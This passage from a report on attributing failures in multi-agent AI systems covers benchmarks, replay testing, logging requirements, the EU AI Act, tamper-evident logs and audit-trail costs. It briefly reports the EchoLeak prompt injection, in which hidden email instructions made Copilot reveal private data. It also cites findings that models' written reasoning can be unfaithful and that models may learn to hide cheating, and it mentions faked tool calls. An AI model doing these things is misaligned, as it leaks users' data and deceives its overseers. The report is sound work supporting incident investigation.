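| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The runs and labels stay the same from row to row, so the missing records explain the drop. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) also varies only the evidence. Inputs matter more for finding the step than for finding the agent, probably because an agent's role is often enough to identify it even when the exact mistake is unclear.

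Even with all the available information, the step identified as the cause was wrong 70% of the time. In Magentic-One, step accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for errors in the last third. An early planning mistake may look reasonable until a search based on it fails much later, whereas a late mistake usually leaves a visible contradiction nearby.

### Tracing errors back through the log

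A long log contains many steps unrelated to the failure, so several methods first work out which steps fed into which. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes CHIEF, a method that divides a run into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. A language model then writes what each subtask should have achieved. CHIEF works backwards from the failed result, looking for a subtask that fell short, then an agent within it, and finally a step.

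CHIEF then discards suspects that only passed on an earlier error, and errors that a later step repaired. For loops, it uses a separate rule that assigns responsibility to the planning agent if it keeps giving the same command despite repeated errors, and to the other agent if that agent keeps failing while the planner tries sensible alternatives.

Wang, Wu and colleagues report that CHIEF has a step accuracy of 29.31% on the long Who&When logs and 52.00% on the short ones. Liao and colleagues list 45.60% for CHIEF on the short logs, in a comparison where no method was given the correct answer to the original question. Investigators often won't have that answer, so the lower figure is the safer guide to practical use.

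Liao and colleagues' own method, EMFA, also traces information backwards from the failure. It then traces forwards, marking where an error entered, changed, spread or disappeared. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep trying without making progress. The two searches produce at most four possible causes, and a language model judges which of them, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

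EMFA reaches a step accuracy of 32.76% on the long logs and 50.00% on the short ones. Its lead over CHIEF on the long logs is equivalent to two runs out of 58. Without the loop search, step accuracy on the short logs falls to 33.33%, so unproductive repetition seems to be an important kind of failure there. Replacing GPT-4o, the language model EMFA used, with any of three newer open models lowers step accuracy on the short logs to about 40%.

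Wang reports a much higher figure for AgentTrace, tested on 550 synthetic failures. The tool links consecutive steps by the same agent, the sending of each message to its receipt, and data to the steps that use it. These links are close to Lamport's happened-before relation with shared data added. The tool follows the links backwards from the visible error and ranks the steps it reaches. Its top-ranked step was correct in 94.9% of cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4 reading the whole log.

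The score reflects the benchmark's design more than performance on real incidents. Each failure had 8 to 15 actions and exactly one planted bug, and Wang put 60% of the bugs at steps 2 and 3. A version of the ranking that used only position, such as a step's distance from the start and from the visible error, still scored 87.3%. Wang argues that early decisions also shape what follows in deployed systems. That may be true, but the benchmark can't show it because Wang chose where to put the bugs. However, AgentTrace also found 92.7% of the late bugs, so it wasn't just picking early steps. Its most common type of failure was on runs with several plausible causes, which one would expect to see outside a benchmark.

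### Newer models

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Who&When using only a prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the correct step in 52.38% of the short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.29% of the long ones. The highest accuracy for identifying the agent was 82.14%, by Claude Opus 5 on the long logs.

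These percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, about half of the benchmark, so they don't support ranking the models directly against EMFA. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 at finding steps on the long logs by a single run. But even without any special method, the newer models clearly do far better than the 2025 baseline, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since.

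The study's main experiment tested whether small models fail because they can't recognise the responsible step or because they recognise it but don't report it. Zheng and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity at each step and estimates whether that step is the labelled error. On the short logs, Qwen 7B, a small open model, identified the labelled step 14.29% of the time with the best prompt, and the probe did so 47.62% of the time. The researchers then fed the model's own internal signals about the failing step into the parts that produce its answer, which raised the accuracy of the written answer to 30.16%.

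The researchers conclude that models often have the relevant information but leave it out of their answers. But the probe's advantage may be partly unfair because, unlike the prompted model, it learned from labelled examples, including any habits the experts had in choosing steps. The improvement in the written answers is better evidence, although the researchers also used labelled examples to find which internal signals to connect.

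Training helps in other studies too. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a model that found 81.01% of the responsible agents and 63.29% of the steps that caused failures in a different dataset.

| Method | Test data | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Who&When, long / short logs | 77.6% / 76.8% | 29.3% / 52.0% |
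| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, long / short logs | 74.1% / 66.7% | 32.8% / 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompt only | Part of Who&When, long / short logs | 67.9% / 65.1% | 35.7% / 52.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Other runs | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| Wang | Synthetic failures | not reported | 94.9% |

At these rates, the tools can help an investigator decide which part of a long log to read first. They are not accurate enough to establish responsibility, particularly on long logs, where even the best of them identify the wrong step more often than the right one.

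### The assumption that one agent acts at a time

Zhang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, CHIEF and EMFA all assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. Jiang and colleagues connect each step only to its neighbours in the log, and DCFA allows influence only from a lower-numbered step to a higher-numbered one. In all these tests, the solver receives the steps in a complete and correct order.

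That suits Magentic-One, where the orchestrator assigns one task at a time. When agents work at the same time, somebody has to establish the order first, and a mistake there carries over into the attribution. If software sorted the purchasing logs by timestamp, DCFA's rule would forbid any link from R's write to T's read, and even a skilled reader of the log could not trace the 10,000 back to R.

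The rule of choosing the earliest error also fails when errors are concurrent. Suppose two agents on different machines make mistakes at about the same time, and correcting either would have saved the run. Vector clocks may show that neither mistake causally preceded the other, in which case the records contain no earliest error. A benchmark with numbered steps would still mark one answer right and the other wrong.

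AgentTrace comes closest to handling concurrency, because its links don't require a complete order. But every step in its test logs is still numbered, and 70% of a step's score comes from position features, some of which rely on that numbering.

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work at the same time, but did not examine which agent caused a failure. In its 200 tasks, a main agent keeps working while up to three helpers run, and receives their results as they arrive. In one example, a helper reports that a program has passed its tests, and another helper then changes the program. The report was true when written but no longer applies to the current version, and no message warns the main agent.

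Nine models completed an average of 26.0% of the tasks when results arrived during the work, and 29.7% when all the results arrived together at the end. Every model did worse when results arrived during the work, by 1 to 6 percentage points. The helpers ran again for each condition, so some of the difference may come from their work rather than the timing.

The researchers also scored how well the main agent handled each result, including whether it preserved valid work and repeated the necessary checks. The average score was 32.6 out of 100, but only 8.6 when a helper's report arrived twice, partly because some runs ended before the second copy came. A log with one agent per step would represent these failures badly, since the mistake lies in how a result relates to work done in the meantime.

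Natural arrival times are hard to reproduce, so Zeng and colleagues used a controller that holds each result until the task reaches a chosen state. An investigator could use the same controller to help attribute a failure, by delivering a result earlier or later with the same contents and checking whether the outcome changes. None of the attribution benchmarks described above includes such a test.

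### Testing a suspect by rerunning the system

When a language model reads a log and picks out a step as the cause of a failure, its answer is a hypothesis about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. An investigator can test the hypothesis by replay, which means restoring the system to its state just before the suspected step, changing that step, and letting the agents continue.

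DoVer, built by Ma and colleagues, automatically tests hypotheses about what caused a failure. It divides a failed run into separate attempts, and a language model suggests what the mistake was in each. A model then rewrites the plan or an instruction from the orchestrator, and DoVer reruns the agents three times from that point. If at least two of the runs succeed, DoVer counts the hypothesis as validated. If the agents follow the new instruction in at least two runs but still fail without much progress, it counts the hypothesis as refuted.

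On three sets of web research tasks, DoVer tested 234 hypotheses. It validated 49, partly validated 16 and refuted 46. The remaining 123, more than half, were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the new instruction. In one run, the browsing agent had to go to the bottom of an article but could scroll only one page at a time. After the researchers added a tool for scrolling to the end and improved PDF handling, DoVer repaired three of the inconclusive cases.

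Replay can refute an explanation that someone who only read it might well have believed. In one case, the model attributed the failure to a browsing agent not finding a file, although the agent had already opened it. In the replay, DoVer told the agent to open the file. The agent did so, and the run still failed.

Replay also improved attribution slightly in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, where rerunning the system to check suspected causes raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

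A successful repair does not prove that the original step caused the failure. Ma and colleagues found that several different changes could repair the same run. A new instruction may also help the agents work around a problem that arose elsewhere.

The system might also have succeeded on a second try with no change at all. If an unchanged rerun succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least two successes in three runs is

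3*p*² − 2*p*³

If *p* is 30%, a useless change would pass DoVer's test for a validated hypothesis about 22% of the time. The investigator therefore needs to rerun the system with and without the change and compare the results.

Ma and colleagues couldn't replay the published Who&When logs because a list of messages is not enough to restore a system's state, so they ran the tasks again and saved a checkpoint at every step. They also excluded agents that work asynchronously, noting that such systems would need additional instrumentation.

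### Why the same input can produce a different run

Language models normally choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should in principle give the same output.

In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

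The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the group can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens have almost the same score, that small difference can change which one the model outputs, and every later token then depends on the new text. He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

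Such a small difference can change the rest of the run. If one wording leads an agent to search for "Queens" and another for "New York City", it reads different web pages and may send different instructions to the other agents. Web pages also change between the incident and the replay. When several agents work at once, their messages may arrive in a new order, so an investigator who changes one step without controlling the timing can't be sure whether that change or the new order altered the outcome.

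An investigator can avoid some of this by replaying the recorded outputs up to the suspected step, as DoVer does by restoring a checkpoint. After the change, the agents are in a situation that never occurred, so there are no recorded outputs to replay, and the rest of the run can go differently each time.

Repeated runs therefore give a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose M is a language model that sometimes refuses large orders. The investigator restores the purchasing system to the moment T's request reaches M and runs it 100 times, and the company overbuys in 80 of the runs. With an added instruction to check the month's needs, it overbuys in 30 of 100. The instruction lowered the risk by about 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 12. With only three runs of each version and the same underlying rates, the instruction would have about a one-in-six chance of appearing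 to make no difference or to make things worse.

Such a probability describes what the system tends to do from a given state, which may differ from what happened in the incident. Rerunning the purchase without R's write, however many times, won't reveal R's part in it, because the backup W writes instead. A replay can reveal that part only if the investigator also keeps W from writing.

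## The records an investigation would need, and what they cost

An investigator can rerun the purchase with W held back only if the records show that W was there. W's only recorded action was reading the file at 50. Because W did nothing afterward, a company that wanted to save space would probably drop that entry first.

The following records would let an investigator answer all three questions about the purchase.

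| Record | Question it helps to answer | What goes wrong in the example without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured clock error for each agent | What came first? | The stamps put T's read (50) before R's write (70), and nobody can tell how far to trust them |
| Sequence number for each agent's events | What came first? | If somebody deletes T's read from its log, no gap in the numbers gives the deletion away |
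| Message and parent identifiers | What could have influenced what? | If T had sent forty requests, nobody could tell which one M approved at 110 |
| Version of the data read, and version replaced by each write | What could have influenced what? | Nothing connects R's write to T's read, so R seems to have had no part in the order |
| Full input to each decision | What could have influenced what? | T may have taken 10,000 from the file or made it up |
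| Tool results | What made the difference? | The log shows that T sent an order but not whether the supplier accepted it, so the harm itself is in doubt |
| Model, instructions and settings | What made the difference? | Nobody can rerun M, or find out that W would have written 10,000 too |
| Checks that led to no action | What made the difference? | W disappears, and the investigator wrongly concludes that the company would have bought the right amount without R's mistake |

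A measured clock error is much more useful than a tolerance. Suppose R's software had logged that its clock was 30 milliseconds ahead and T's that its clock was 20 behind, with each measurement accurate to within 2 milliseconds. R's write, stamped 70, then happened between 38 and 42, and T's read, stamped 50, happened between 68 and 72. The write therefore came first, even though both clocks were badly off. Software that corrects a clock has to estimate the error anyway, so it only needs to save that estimate and record any sudden step in the clock.

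Records of checks that led to no action are the hardest to define, because an agent may consider and reject dozens of options before each step. A workable rule is to log every read of shared data by an agent that had the authority to change it, together with the condition the agent was testing. W's entry would then show that it looked for a figure, found 10,000 and left it unchanged.

The investigators of the July 2026 incident had the agents' messages and tool calls, often with written reasoning, but no times for individual actions. They could still tell from those records that the agent behind the main message board didn't know about the earlier board, which timestamps alone could not have shown.

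### A framework for incidents involving AI agents

Ezell and colleagues start with a list of the causes an investigator might suspect, then work out which records would confirm or exclude each one. System factors come from how developers built the agent, for example its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous task or a tool that isn't working. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice an input, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. In the purchasing incident, the wrong figure in the file is a contextual factor for T. If T should have noticed that the figure was ten times too high, its failure to do so is a cognitive error.

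The framework calls for three categories of information. Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including filters. System documentation and access covers the exact version, settings, change history and, for serious incidents, access to the model itself. Tool information includes what each tool did and returned, and its state before, during and after the agent used it.

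The framework therefore already includes most of the last four records in the table. A complete activity log would also contain W's read of the file. The framework also includes a history of changes to the model and the software around it, which the table lacks. If R and W had both started using last year's total after somebody edited their instructions, that afternoon's events would show two agents making the same mistake, and the change history would point to the edit.

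It is much less useful for establishing the order of events between agents. It mentions timestamps and identifiers only as metadata. Its recommendations don't include a clock tolerance or a shared code for the sender and receiver of each message to record. A company could follow them and still hand over four complete logs in which T appears to read version 7 before R writes it. The tool's recorded state might show the version number, but only if somebody had thought to include it.

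This gap probably comes from the methods the framework builds on. Aviation accident investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to one person's error, and Ezell and colleagues do the same for one agent. Their case study, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak, also involves a single agent. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data. The public advisories don't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a request from its user or recognised them as foreign and complied anyway. The full input and the agent's written reasoning would help decide between these explanations, and nobody would have to establish the order of events.

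### The EU AI Act and the draft standards

The EU's AI Act requires logs only from "high-risk" systems. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, lists high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Safety components of regulated products are also high-risk. An agent that buys supplies for a company would normally fall outside these categories, so the Act's logging rules wouldn't apply to R, W, T or M.

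As adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system in use, but the article mostly leaves their contents to the provider, the company that supplies the system. It specifies contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only the logs that the provider or deployer controls.

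None of the three articles requires identifiers that link one agent's records to another's or sets a clock tolerance. Even if two providers each kept flawless logs for six months, an investigator might still be unable to match a message sent by one agent to its receipt by the other.

The duties also start later than planned. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The stated reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Most systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

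Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, is in a different chapter, and the amendment didn't change its date. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu therefore gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka gives the two later dates. The bank's answer makes more sense in practice, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Until then, no system counts as high-risk, so no provider could owe a report.

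Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That rule protects the evidence a replay needs, but it binds only the reporting provider. If T and W came from different companies, W's provider could update W the next morning without knowing about the incident.

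Reporting under Article 73 depends on a causal link. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) uses a but-for test, under which a malfunction is causal if "the harm in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. A reasonable likelihood of such a link is enough, and indirect effects count. Suppose a purchase like the one in the example were serious enough to report, and R and W came from different providers. R's provider could argue that if R had not written the figure, W would have, and the company would have bought the same 10,000 units at the same moment. W's provider could reply that W did nothing. The word "concrete" might preserve the case against R, but only if the harm includes the fact that the figure came from version 7, and people would not normally describe a bad purchase that way.

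Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticizes the draft more broadly, arguing that it is hard to hold a single provider accountable when agents interact, and that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report. In a policy brief for the Canadian institute Mila, Nugteren notes that shared protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol already let agents from different providers work together on a large scale. Those protocols would be a natural place to put linking identifiers, since every message passes through them in a known format.

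A separate set of rules covers the most capable general-purpose models. The draft code of practice for these models, which Ezell and colleagues quote, calls for the chain of events only "as far as it is reconstructable". This limit is sensible, but it means a company with poor records has to explain less than a company with good ones.

The details may still come from technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally adopted for the purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Two drafts deal with logging. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, defines common requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025). Its European counterpart is CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported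 in June that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment.

Neither counted as a harmonised standard by October 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service timeline updated that month, lists only one published so far, on quality management. The free preview of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) contains only cover pages and voting dates, so readers can't tell from it whether the standard requires links between agents or any clock accuracy. If it requires neither, a provider could meet the standard and still produce logs like the ones in the purchasing incident.

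### How far the records can be trusted

Even a complete set of records is useless if somebody has rewritten it. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and it changes completely if a single character changes. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it. If *e*ₖ is entry number *k* and *H* is the function that calculates fingerprints, then

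*h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁, *e*ₖ)

T's log has four entries. Suppose somebody who wants to protect R later changes the first one from "read version 7" to "read version 6". That changes all four fingerprints, so anyone who kept a copy of the original fourth fingerprint can tell that the log has changed. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all four, so the system has to send its latest fingerprint regularly to somebody outside that person's reach, such as another company.

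A hash chain does not protect against an entry that was false when it was first recorded. If T's software had recorded version 6 at the time, every fingerprint would match. The fingerprints would also match for the faked tool calls in the July transcripts if the agents could add text before the system sealed the entry.

PeerReview, a system published by Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel in 2007, catches some false entries by comparing the logs of senders and receivers. Every machine keeps its log as a hash chain. When T sends M a request, it attaches the chain's latest fingerprint, digitally signed, which commits T to a log that contains the request. M returns a signed receipt, which commits M in the same way. If M later produces a log without the request, T can show the receipt. If M gives one log to T and a different one to an auditor, the signed fingerprints won't fit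 into a single chain, and anyone who compares them can prove that the logs differ.

Each machine also has witnesses, other machines that regularly fetch its log and check it against the signed fingerprints that others have collected. The witnesses then rerun the machine's software on the recorded inputs to see whether it would have sent the same messages. A mismatch is evidence that a third party can verify. A machine that fails to answer is only suspected, since it may just be slow. If every machine has at least one honest witness, the system eventually exposes or suspects any machine whose misbehaviour shows in its messages to honest machines, and it never produces proof against an honest machine.

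PeerReview would need two changes for AI agents. First, the file system would also have to take part, signing a statement of which version it gave to whom, because R and T never exchange a message. Second, the reruns would have to change, because they work only if the same input always gives the same output, and language models usually don't behave that way. The log could treat the model's output as one more input. Witnesses could then check that the software around the model did what the output called for, but not that the model had really produced that output.

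Comparing logs can also miss collusion. If T and M agreed to log an approval that M never gave, their records would match. The comparison is most useful when the parties have opposing interests, as a buyer and a supplier do.

An agent's explanation of its own behaviour needs different treatment, because it can be wrong even when the log records it accurately. Ezell and colleagues warn that the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions too, and gave plausible justifications that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Ezell and colleagues also cite a finding by Baker and colleagues that models penalised in training for writing about cheating may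 learn to hide the cheating.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping because an investigator can test it. Suppose T wrote that it was ordering 10,000 units because that figure was in the file. The investigator restores T to its state just before it read the file, changes the figure to 1,000 and reruns T several times. If T nearly always orders 1,000, the test supports its explanation. If T still orders 10,000, the figure came from somewhere else.

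### What the Consolidated Audit Trail has cost

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a good test of whether keeping all these records is too expensive, because the SEC predicted its running costs in 2016 and its actual budgets are public. The figures for 2016 and 2025 come from the SEC's March 2026 order in the Federal Register, and the figure for 2026 comes from PRIA.

| Estimate or budget | Annual cost |
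|---|---|
| SEC estimate, 2016 | $55.8 million |
| 2025 budget, as first approved | about $249 million |
| 2025 budget, revised in May 2025 | about $228 million |
| 2025 budget, revised in November 2025 | about $188 million |
| 2026 budget | about $156 million |

The first budget for 2025 was more than four times the estimate, and the budget for 2026 is still almost three times as high. The SEC blames the overrun largely on growth in trading. The 2016 plan expected the database to hold 29 petabytes of raw data, but the company that runs it projected 820 to 830 petabytes for 2025. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.)

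Each event is cheap to record. In 2022 the cloud fees were $136 million for 109 trillion events, or about $1.25 per million. In 2024 they were $135 million for 154 trillion events, or about 88 cents per million. The unit cost fell by 30%, but volume grew enough that the total fees barely changed.

Much of that volume has little value as evidence. Quotes from options market makers, who revise their prices constantly, make up about 98% of events on the options exchanges and 44% of all transaction volume in CAT. The SEC's order therefore lets CAT delete those quotes after six months, along with price quotes from the public options feed, which account for a quarter of the storage costs. CAT can also delete unfinished versions of its data after 15 days. These deletions, together with a shorter retention period for all other data, should save $23.5 million to $32 million a year.

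Linking the records costs far less than storing them. CAT expects to save only $2 million to $3 million a year by ending the daily provisional links between orders, and a single linking run at a regulator's request should cost around $8,000 to $12,000. An organisation that has to save money should therefore cut bulky, low-value data before it cuts the identifiers.

The cut in the retention period for the remaining data, from six years to three, is harder to defend. Only 750 of the 38,028 searches that regulators made with CAT's query tool between January and November 2025 concerned trades more than three years old, which supports the cut. But the SEC acknowledged that regulators need older data, because they generally have five years to bring a securities fraud case. Regulators will have to save copies before the data is deleted or request records from exchanges and brokers.

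The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, supported the cut as long as it did not delay the retirement of an older reporting system or noticeably increase regulators' data requests to firms. SIFMA, another industry group, warned that the cut might only move the cost to brokers, and asked the SEC to consider cheap archive storage instead. Archiving seems the better option based on CAT's own estimates. Deleting data after three years would save $8.8 million to $12 million a year, while moving it to an archive until it was five years old would save $7.2 million to $9.8 million. Deletion would thus save only about $2 million more a year, a little over 1% of the 2026 budget, and it can remove records that investigators still need. US authorities charged Navinder Sarao almost five years after the flash crash, and a futures database with CAT's new rule would have deleted its records of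 that day long before.

AI agents produce far fewer events than a stock market, but each event can contain far more text. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and each step adds 4 kilobytes to what its model reads. If the software saves the whole input at every step, it stores the first step's text 1,000 times and uses about 2 gigabytes in total. If it saves only the new text and a note of anything dropped from the input, it uses 4 megabytes. For 1,200 such agents, the totals are 2.4 terabytes and just under 5 gigabytes. Images and long web pages would raise both figures, but most companies can afford to keep a record of the full input if they save only what changes.

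The CAT experience also suggests keeping some records longer than others. Sequence numbers, identifiers, version numbers and clock errors take up a few hundred bytes per event, so a company could keep them for many years. It could delete the full text much sooner unless somebody reported an incident. An investigator arriving after the deletion could still work out the order of events and the routes of influence, but would have little hope of finding out what caused the incident.

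### Privacy, trade secrets and logs held by different firms

Keeping less data saves storage and reduces the harm if the records are stolen. A full record of an agent's inputs can include customers' emails, medical details and bank statements, and a thief who copied it would get all of them at once.

In January 2026 the SEC approved an amendment to separate customers' identities from the events recorded in CAT. It ended the reporting of names, addresses and dates of birth, and ordered the deletion of those already in the database. The change should save $7 million to $9 million a year. As PRIA explains, regulators can still connect trades to a person, because CAT can give each customer a code and regulators can ask the broker for the account details. An investigator needs to know whether two orders came from the same customer much more often than they need to know who the customer is.

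Replacing private information with codes works less well for AI agents, because that information is often the evidence. If an agent misread a patient's letter, investigators can do without the patient's name, but they can't examine the error without the letter. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted log in the incident report and keeping the complete one for investigators who ask. As an example of existing retention practice, they cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. Ezell and colleagues would keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for instance when an agent can spend a user's money.

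Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers an arrangement under which the two providers normally stored nothing. When several agents work together, one such customer can leave a gap in everyone's records. Keeping a fingerprint of each deleted input would partly fill that gap. If T's company had deleted the text T read but kept its fingerprint, and the file system still had version 7, an investigator could confirm that version 7 matched the fingerprint. The software should mix a secret random number into each fingerprint, because otherwise anyone could recover a short entry such as "10,000" by trying every likely figure until one matched.

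Trade secrets raise a similar problem, since an agent's instructions and surrounding software may be a large part of what its developer sells. Investigators don't need these to be published, which would be unreasonable after every incident. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers let investigators examine the system on site or through a restricted connection, with the level of access based on the severity of the incident. They cite as a precedent the UK and US AI safety institutes' joint testing of OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The July investigation, in which outsiders read OpenAI's transcripts, is a better precedent because it followed an actual incident. Both relied on the developer's consent, and Ezell and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to share findings that reflect badly on them.

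The hardest objection concerns logs that belong to different firms. A central database like CAT solves this by collecting them in one place, but somebody has to run it and pay for it, and firms have fought over both. SIFMA complains of "insular decision making" and significant cost overruns in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. It represents firms that help pay for CAT, but the budgets support its point about costs. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) describes how the SEC responded with a plan to take CAT over from 29 exchanges and associations and fund it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same data.

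Companies whose agents work together could manage without a central database. Each could keep its own logs and exchange only signed fingerprints and message identifiers, as PeerReview's machines do. Each company's prompts and customer data would stay hidden from the others, but it could not alter its logs afterwards without being detected. The companies would also need to agree in advance that all of them will stop deleting logs when one reports an incident. Otherwise, the company that notices the problem may preserve its logs while the company whose agent started it deletes the matching entries on schedule.
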